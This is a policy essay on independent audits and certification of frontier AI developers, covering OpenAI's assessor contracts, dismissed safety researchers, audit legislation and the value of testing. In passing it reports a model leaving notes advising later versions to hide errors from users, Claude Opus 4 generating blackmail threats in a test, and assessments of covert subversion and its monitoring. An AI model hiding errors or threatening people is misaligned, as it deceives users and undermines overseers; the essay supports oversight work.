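After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood examine its internal records. Because they were reconstructing a past event, complete records mattered more than access to a model. The examination was planned for two days. According to Reuters, it took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

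The published accounts don't show that OpenAI left the gaps on purpose. But if the contract had held the researchers to two days, they would have had to draw conclusions from incomplete data. They had too much material to read in any case, and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

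OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually received. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

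Changes of emphasis can matter as much as redactions, because many readers remember only the first finding. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the company's objections and the auditor's answers and, where appropriate, including them in the final record. A reader could then see what OpenAI asked for and what the researchers conceded.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

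In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was frightening their former colleagues.

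OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond the events in the letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

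OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers may be unable to prove what their managers told them in conversation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR in November, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to end that relationship has not come true so far. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who followed the dispute might reasonably decide to tell an assessor as little as possible. A contract can reduce this risk by stating in writing what staff may tell assessors and protecting them from punishment for sharing it.

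### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people with knowledge of the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position with some evaluators.

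Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

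A developer's right to redact confidential information can amount to a right to approve the report, depending on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If everything an assessor learns inside the company is confidential, the developer can remove almost any finding. Practice has also varied more than OpenAI's reply suggests. In the monitoring exercise of July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

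Editorial control by developers can make clean reports less reliable, as the invented figures from the earlier example show. There, the team tested 1,000 models and caught 60 of the 100 flawed ones, and 4.3% of its clean reports were wrong. Now suppose that developers can persuade the team to soften half of its 60 damaging reports until they look clean. Of the 970 clean reports, 70, or 7.2%, would then be wrong. If developers could soften all 60, a model with a clean report would have a 10% chance of being flawed, the same as before the test.

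Letting developers withdraw secretly has a similar effect. Suppose the team has to report honestly, but a developer can quietly end the contract after a damaging draft and hire a second team with the same detection rate. If the teams' misses are independent, the second team will clear 24 of the 60 flawed models that the first team caught. Readers will then see only the 964 clean reports, of which 64 (6.6%) are for flawed models.

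Developers have a stronger case for delaying publication than for vetoing it, because publishing a weakness before they have repaired it could help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles, published by OpenAI in September, that would give developers time to fix problems before a report appears. The contract needs a deadline, because otherwise a developer could prolong the repairs until people lost interest in the report.

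### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
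3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Subversion here means working covertly against the developer's intentions. OpenAI already had reason to worry about it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors from users.

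Apollo will publish one report on the claim about training and another on the remaining three. It will receive relevant code and training data, along with records of the models' reasoning and rewards during training, and will be able to question intermediate versions. This access covers only the models, periods and questions the two sides have agreed. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

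OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must send any follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says her team skipped a safety check before a training run. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it in writing. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

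This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that have no written record, such as pressure from a manager to finish a test quickly.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is better than the terms METR and Redwood accepted in July, since readers will at least know when important evidence is missing.

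The other agreements are less detailed. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests of alignment after training are adequate, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

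Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, but it should not count as an independent check.

The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the two earlier assessments.

| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI pilot (Apollo) |
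|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most capable internal models, unedited reasoning and company information | Internal records, with fuller transcripts only on the last visit | Agreed models, periods and questions, with training data and intermediate versions |
| Time on site | One-month assessment; no site visits described in METR's summary | Six days over three visits | Four months |
| Staff interviews | None described in METR's summary | A main technical contact at OpenAI | Employees whom OpenAI authorises |
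| Redaction | Companies could remove their confidential information; METR disclosed this only if highly relevant | OpenAI removed confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Approval | Companies approved the use of their confidential information, but not the report | Authors kept their conclusions but edited emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

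Apollo has far more time than the Hugging Face investigators had, and its access to training records resembles AAL-2. But Apollo's four questions concern how models behave, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also include interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff about how the company makes decisions. Transluce's work in 2027 may fill part of that gap.

### Whether this is employee-level access

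On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. The terms for Apollo fall well short of that. An OpenAI researcher who wanted to know why a training run went wrong could presumably ask a colleague who worked on it, without waiting for the company's permission.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Under Apollo's terms, an unauthorised employee can approach the assessors, but OpenAI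 has to be involved before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem confidentially is unlikely to accept that.

Mother Jones also reported that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams. It cited a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. That month, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Apollo also thinks a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, and described its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

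OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

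These answers are a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary assessments, but he notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the September pledge and fears that the company is retreating from it. Practical difficulty only partly excuses OpenAI, because Anthropic had given METR close to employee-level access a month earlier. The simplest test will be whether OpenAI's next agreements let assessors choose whom to interview.

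### Terms to look for

If a developer or assessor keeps a contract secret, it should at least publish the terms on scope, access and publication. Without those terms, readers can't rule out interference, although the omission doesn't prove it.

| Contract term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Both sides announce the assessment before it starts and disclose any early end | The developer drops an assessor after a bad draft and publishes a later, cleaner report |
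| The assessor can widen the scope if it finds something worrying | A riskier model or an earlier training run falls just outside the agreed questions |
| The assessor gets the same access as the developer's own evaluators, and the report lists every refusal and its reason | The assessor can't check the evidence behind the developer's conclusion |
| The assessor receives complete records or draws its own random sample | The developer selects records that look good |
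| Late or incomplete data extends the deadline | The assessor has to reach a conclusion before it has read the important files |
| The assessor chooses whom to interview in private, and the developer can't punish staff for answering | Employees know about a problem and keep quiet |
| The assessor controls the conclusions, summary and emphasis | A serious finding ends up on page 40 |
| The developer can request redactions only for listed reasons, and the report marks each one | The missing paragraph contains the main evidence |
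| The report appears by a fixed date, after a set time for repairs | The developer delays it until after the release |

Redaction needs the most careful wording, since a developer can nearly always find some reason to call a damaging passage confidential. The developer and the outside team in the invented case could agree to this:

> The developer has ten working days after receiving the draft to correct factual errors and request redactions. It may request a redaction only to protect personal data, a security detail or a trade secret that it identifies to the assessor. The assessor will mark each redaction in the report, give the reason and state whether the missing text bears on a conclusion. If the parties disagree, an arbitrator both have accepted in advance will read the passage and decide within ten working days. The assessor may publish everything else while the arbitrator decides.

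## Issuing, relying on and withdrawing a certificate

An insurer or business customer with no time to read a 60-page report may rely on a one-page certificate instead. The certificate therefore has to state the limits of the assessment as well as its result.

### What to put on the certificate

The outside team in the invented case could issue this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of 300 attempts to get instructions for five named nerve agents succeeded between 2 and 20 March 2026 |
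| Standard | The scoring guide of 27 February 2026, applied by two outside chemists |
| Version | Build 4.2.1, identified by its file fingerprint, with the safeguards that customers have |
| Evidence seen | All 300 transcripts, and the developer's server logs of the same sessions |
| Evidence not seen | Training data, other builds, the model without safeguards, and use inside the company |
| Confidence | The transcripts contain 120 different approaches. If real attacks resemble these, fewer than 2.5% should succeed (95% upper bound). In a separate trial, the team found six of ten planted flaws |
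| Not covered | Other weapons, stolen copies, and attackers who spend more than two hours on an attempt |
| Payment | The developer paid $400,000, due whatever the result |
| Expiry | 20 September 2026 |
| Void earlier if | The developer retrains the model, changes its safeguards or lets customers train it further; anyone gets usable instructions for one of the five agents; or the records prove incomplete |

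The 2.5% comes from the formula used earlier for 300 attempts, with 120 in place of 300. An insurer who read only "no successes in 300 attempts" might assume the stronger bound of 1%. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, so it changes if anyone alters them. An auditor with access to the developer's servers can use it to check that customers are getting the tested build.

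The certificate needs an expiry date even if the developer never changes build 4.2.1, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody publishes a promising method the team did not try. The chance of this happening at least once is about 26% within six months (1 − 0.95^6), 46% within a year and 84% within three years. Nobody knows the true monthly figure, but certifiers who publish the figure they assumed can justify the expiry date, and more cautious readers can stop relying on the certificate sooner.

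The list of voiding events is useful only if somebody reports them, so the contract should require the developer to tell the team about any relevant change before releasing it to customers. The team should keep a public register showing which certificates are valid, expired or withdrawn, so that an insurer can check on the day it renews a policy. Without a register, the developer could keep showing customers the March certificate for years.

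The register should also give the reason for each withdrawal. If the developer retrains the model, the March result still holds for build 4.2.1, and an insurer that relied on it in April made no mistake. If the team learns that the developer withheld 40 transcripts, the certificate was never justified, and everyone who relied on it needs to reconsider their decision.

### Certifying a process, a product or a claim

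ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its requirements include a policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Four months later it released Claude Opus 4, the model that generated threats to reveal a fictional employee's affair. This does not contradict the certificate, which covered the company's procedures and not the behaviour of any model.

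ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, for example by specifying what auditors need to know about AI. A certifier that meets it should be competent to audit procedures, but its staff might still be unable to break a model's safeguards. A buyer who needs that skill should ask for the results of a planted-flaw test.

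AIUC-1, the AI Underwriting Company's standard, is closer to a product standard. It applies to AI agents, such as customer-service systems, and covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification includes technical tests of the agent and checks on the company's policies. The certificate lasts a year, but testing continues every quarter, so the certifier is more likely to notice a change than with yearly checks. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its agents based on this certification.

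Insurance gives the organisation behind a certificate a reason to be strict, since it or its partners lose money when a certified agent causes an insured loss. But this applies only up to the policy limit. With a limit of $50 million, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $5 billion one, so it has little financial reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger one. AIUC-1 is therefore better evidence about common business failures than about catastrophes. The insurer also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns nothing from agents it refuses to insure.

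In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low, but not completely negligible. METR agreed with this estimate but disagreed with parts of the reasoning, doubted some of the evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. A certificate marked "pass" would have hidden those disagreements, which matter to anyone who wants to apply Anthropic's argument to a newer model. For example, if METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of what Opus 4 could not yet do, the same argument could fail for a more capable successor.

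### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to make large AI developers hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 for developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

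California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 concerns organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 and open the registry by 1 January 2029.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026.

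Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees.

The table compares the main terms. Its entries for the American measures are based on the texts in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

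| | Who approves assessors | What they check | Who sees the report | What follows from a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires an auditor who meets the Act's conditions | Whether the developer obeys the Act and follows its own safety framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fines for false statements by the developer, up to $1 million and then $3 million; none for the auditor |
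| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Risks from an AI system, or controls needed to comply with state law | The client; no duty to publish | The agency can suspend or end its approval |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors without endorsing them | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client; no duty to publish | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
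| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer chooses evaluators who meet the code's criteria | Large-scale ("systemic") risks from a model | The European AI Office | The Commission can fine a developer that misleads it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department licenses verifiers; developers choose their own auditors | Verifiers: whether precautions are adequate. Auditors: whether the developer follows its framework | The Commerce Department and, with redactions, the public | A verifier can lose its licence; a developer can pay up to $1 million a day for misrepresenting a verifier's findings |

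The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator. A company that lied to customers or investors about an audit might still break consumer-protection or securities law. Readers need to see the company's contract with its auditor to learn who chose the auditor, what the auditor checked and who controlled the report.

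An Illinois auditor does not have to decide whether a developer's safety framework is strict enough, so a developer could set its danger thresholds very high, follow them and still receive a clean report. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer is allowed to forbid notes and copies. California will require registered auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for ten years, so an auditor who wanted to use one audit for both states might struggle to satisfy California's rule under Illinois's restrictions.

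The largest fine under the Illinois Act is $3 million, or 0.6% of the lowest revenue at which the audit rule applies, so it may not deter a rich developer on its own. The Act also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for violations. Because the Act sets no penalty for auditors, a customer who relied on a false audit report would need to use other laws, such as those on fraud or negligence.

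Customers might mistake an auditor's listing in California's registry for proof of competence, because auditors will have to display a registration number in their advertising. To register, auditors mostly have to disclose their methods, standards and accreditations. The law requires them to be competent but doesn't require the agency to test them before they register. Approval under SB 813 is better evidence of competence, because verifiers must show expertise to get it. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit.

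AB 1405 would nevertheless improve many reports. The auditor must list anything within the agreed scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its access. It also can't audit its own work, and its staff can't discuss a job with the client during an audit. The ban on job discussions would have excluded the METR team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the law had covered the assessment. Legislators dropped an earlier 12-month ban on joining the client after an audit, so a favorable report could still lead to a job offer a week later.

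The EU code commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators who have enough access, information and time. A developer can go without them if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search fails to find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators could make the second exception common.

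The FRONTIER Act covers more of the problem than the other measures. Its compliance audits resemble those in Illinois, but the largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this approach because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it.

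If new information shows that a finding of adequate precautions no longer holds, the bill gives the verifier seven days to report this. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. Under Illinois's yearly schedule, by contrast, a failure that begins just after an audit may not appear in an audit report for a year.

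The definition of adequate precautions is much weaker. The precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The people harmed might also not be the ones who benefit. The Commerce Department could set stricter minimum requirements for verifiers, but the bill doesn't cap the probability of a catastrophe.

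The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) presents this as a national standard that would prevent differing state rules. The bill would probably displace the Illinois audits, but California's registry might survive because its duties fall on auditors. Some in the industry think the federal rules would be too burdensome. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

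### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell medical devices in the European Union. PIP could use the mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its design documents and quality system.

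TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested, and PIP's staff hid evidence of the industrial gel before visits. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued the certifier, argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using industrial silicone.

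In Schmitt's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty under the rules at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim later that year. In 2020, the German court accepted in a health insurer's case that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

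French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

A patient could easily have thought the CE mark meant somebody had recently tested the gel. The certifier had mainly checked documents and procedures, which PIP could keep in order while filling implants with something else. A customer could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Audits at the lower assurance levels are also vulnerable to this kind of fraud.

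The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires surprise audits at least once every five years. For AI, surprise checks could be much more frequent and cost far less than a factory visit. Suppose a developer secretly gives customers a different build on one day in ten. Twelve checks of the model's fingerprint on random days would have about a 72% chance of catching this (1 − 0.9^12), while twelve scheduled checks might never catch it. Records of computing use could serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices, since they may reveal training the developer didn't disclose.

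### Protecting certified developers from lawsuits

California considered giving certified developers strong legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by proving that an approved body had certified the model at the time. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so an injured person could have won only with evidence that the developer had been careless. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim.

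Supporters of protection can argue that it would give developers a reason to volunteer for audits that no law requires. It would also offset the legal risk of inviting outsiders in, since a report that lists weaknesses could help somebody sue the developer. And it could be fairer than letting a jury that knows about the accident decide, years later, what a careful developer should have done.

But an affirmative defence would also protect developers whose certificates are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 40 of the 940 that received clean reports had a serious flaw. The defence would have protected the developers of all 40, leaving injured people to bear their own losses or find somebody else to sue. Developers would also look for the most lenient approved certifier, since every certificate would give the same protection.

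A full defence would weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on an extra safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard prevents $10 million in expected damage, so a developer that would have to pay for the accident should buy it. A developer with a full defence would not have to pay, so it would have little reason to buy the safeguard unless the certifier insisted or it feared for its reputation.

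California's final wording is the better rule for now, because there is so little evidence on how many flaws certifiers miss. Under it, a court can give weight to a thorough audit of the right build and little weight to an expired certificate for a different build. A stronger presumption might become reasonable for certifiers with good, independently measured detection rates, as long as it ended when the certificate expired and never covered developers who had withheld evidence.

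Few certifiers could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A non-profit that charged $400,000 for a test could not pay a $1 billion judgment, and might refuse the work if it risked one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act already included a liability shield for verifiers. Under the bill as introduced, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost property could not sue the verifier, and a verifier that followed all the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A careless verifier that missed a fraud like PIP's would therefore probably owe the victims nothing.

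The Commerce Department would, however, have to revoke the verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had reported the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and seen the developer ignore it. Losing the licence is a severe penalty for a specialist firm, so a verifier could protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, and the serious ones might then get lost in a long list.

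Congress could instead make verifiers liable for ordinary negligence up to a fixed limit and require them to insure against it. Germany already caps what financial auditors owe for simple negligence. If the limit were ten times the fee, the hypothetical team could owe at most $4 million for a careless test. That would compensate very few victims of a catastrophe, but an insurer would have a reason to examine the team's methods before selling it a policy.

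## Calculating the value of a test before its result is known

A developer has to decide whether to pay for a test before anyone knows what it will find. Decision theorists judge such purchases by the value of information, which is how much the information is expected to improve a decision. If no possible result would change the decision, the test adds no value to that decision, however well the assessor does it.

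Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give an example from air pollution. Their model estimates that halving emissions from transport would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range of 120 to 800. They suppose the policy is worth its cost only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. On current evidence, the authorities should not adopt it. More research has value because it might show that the true number is above 500, which would change the decision. If the range ran only from 120 to 400, research could make the estimate more precise but couldn't change the decision.

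### The formula

Written in terms of costs, the value of a test is:

V = min_a E(C_a) − E_Z[ min_a E(C_a | Z) ]

- *a* is an action. Here the choice is between releasing the model now and delaying it.
- C_a is the cost of that action, including any harm that follows.
- E means the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability.
- Z is the result of the test, and E(C_a | Z) is the expected cost of an action once the result is known.
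- E_Z is the average over all the results the test might give.
- min_a means choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

To value a test before its result is known, a developer calculates the expected cost of the best choice it could make without the test. It then subtracts the expected cost of making the best choice after seeing the result. Jackson and colleagues call the difference the expected value of sample information. The test is worth buying if this value exceeds the test's price.

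### The invented test

Suppose that build 4.2.1 has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that releasing it with the flaw would cause $200 million of harm. Delaying the launch to rebuild the safeguards would cost $30 million and remove any flaw. If there is a flaw, the outside team has a 60% chance of finding it, the same rate at which it found the planted flaws. It raises no false alarms.

1. Without the test, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million. Delay costs $30 million, so the developer should release.
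2. With the test, there is a 6% chance (0.10 × 0.60) that the team finds a flaw. The developer then delays, which adds 0.06 × $30 million = $1.8 million to the expected cost.
3. There is a 4% chance that the model has a flaw and the team misses it. The developer releases, which adds 0.04 × $200 million = $8 million.
4. In the remaining 90% of cases the model is sound, and releasing it costs nothing.
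5. The expected cost with the test is $9.8 million, so the test is worth $20 million − $9.8 million = $10.2 million.

The $400,000 fee is about 4% of that. A perfect test would be worth $17 million, so no assessor could be worth more than that for this decision.

There is a shortcut when the developer would release without a test, delay after an alarm and release after a clean report:

V = *pd*(L − D) − (1 − *p*)*f*D

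Here *p* is the chance of a flaw, *d* the detection rate, *L* the harm from releasing a flawed model, *D* the cost of delay and *f* the share of sound models that the test wrongly flags.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| None | $10.2 million |
| The team reports a flaw in 10% of sound models | $7.5 million |
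| The chance of a flaw is 1% | $1.0 million |
| The chance of a flaw is 50% | Zero |
| The detection rate is 26% | $4.4 million |
| The detection rate is 88% | $15.0 million |
| The developer acts on only half of the team's findings | $5.1 million |
| The developer releases the model whatever the result | Zero |

A test can be worth less for a riskier model. When the chance of a flaw is 50%, the test is worth nothing because the developer should delay whatever this team reports. Even after a clean report, a 29% chance of a flaw would remain, giving release an expected cost of $57 million, more than delaying would cost. The test is worth most, $15.3 million, when the chance of a flaw is 15%, because releasing and delaying then have the same expected cost. Above about 31%, even a clean report does not justify release, so the test has no value for this decision.

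The confidence interval for the team's detection rate is 26–88%. Narrowing it would help this developer choose between teams, because one that finds 88% of flaws is worth about $10.5 million more than one that finds 26%. The developer should therefore run planted-flaw trials before it hires a team. A narrower interval wouldn't change what the developer should do after a clean report, because the chance of a flaw is already below 15% and a clean report can only lower it.

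A test can also cost more than its fee if it delays the launch. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, a paper on toxicity tests for chemicals, accounts for a test's duration as well as its price and the uncertainty it would reduce. If each day of waiting cost the hypothetical developer $1 million, a ten-day wait would use up nearly all of the $10.2 million.

The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as lessons for the next model. It also assumes that nobody else would have found the flaw in time.

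### Who gains from the test

So far, the calculation has counted the whole $200 million of harm, no matter who suffers it. Suppose the developer would bear $40 million of it, through lost sales and legal claims, and customers and the public would bear the other $160 million. Finding a flaw then saves the developer $10 million, because the developer avoids a $40 million loss by paying $30 million for the delay. With a 6% chance of such a finding, the test is worth $0.6 million to the developer and 0.06 × $160 million = $9.6 million to everyone else.

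The developer would still buy the test for $400,000 but not for $700,000, even though the test is worth $10.2 million to everyone combined. Second-level audits under the scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues start at about $1 million, so a developer in this position wouldn't buy one voluntarily unless it expected the audit to find much more than this test would.

Outsiders receive 94% of the benefit, so there is a good case for funding tests that developers wouldn't buy voluntarily. A levy on developers would be fairer than public money because developers create the danger.

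Paying the fee is not enough if the developer has no reason to act on the result. With a 10% false-alarm rate, only 40% of alarms would be correct. Releasing after an alarm would then cost the developer an expected $16 million (0.40 × $40 million), while delay would cost $30 million. The developer would therefore release anyway, so even a free test would protect nobody. If a law forced it to delay after every alarm, the developer would lose $2.1 million on average, but society as a whole would still gain $7.5 million. A developer that would bear less than $30 million of the harm has no financial reason to delay even when it is certain that the flaw exists.

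Another solution is to make the developer pay for all of the harm. In a 1980 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard proposed that a court could forbid anyone from imposing a large risk of death on others unless they proved they had insurance to cover the damages. If an insurer covered the full $200 million and charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $20 million for the untested model, about $8.5 million after a clean report, and $200 million if the team found a flaw. The developer would rather delay than pay $200 million, so its interest in the test would match the public's. This works only for losses that an insurer can pay.

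### Where real numbers could come from

The developer can estimate the cost of delay from its sales forecasts, and planted flaws give a rough detection rate. The probability and likely size of serious harm are much harder to estimate.

Developers' published safety policies may not help with this calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one policy at 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The policy named dangerous abilities, such as giving expert-level guidance on biological weapons, but didn't say how likely harm would be if a model had them.

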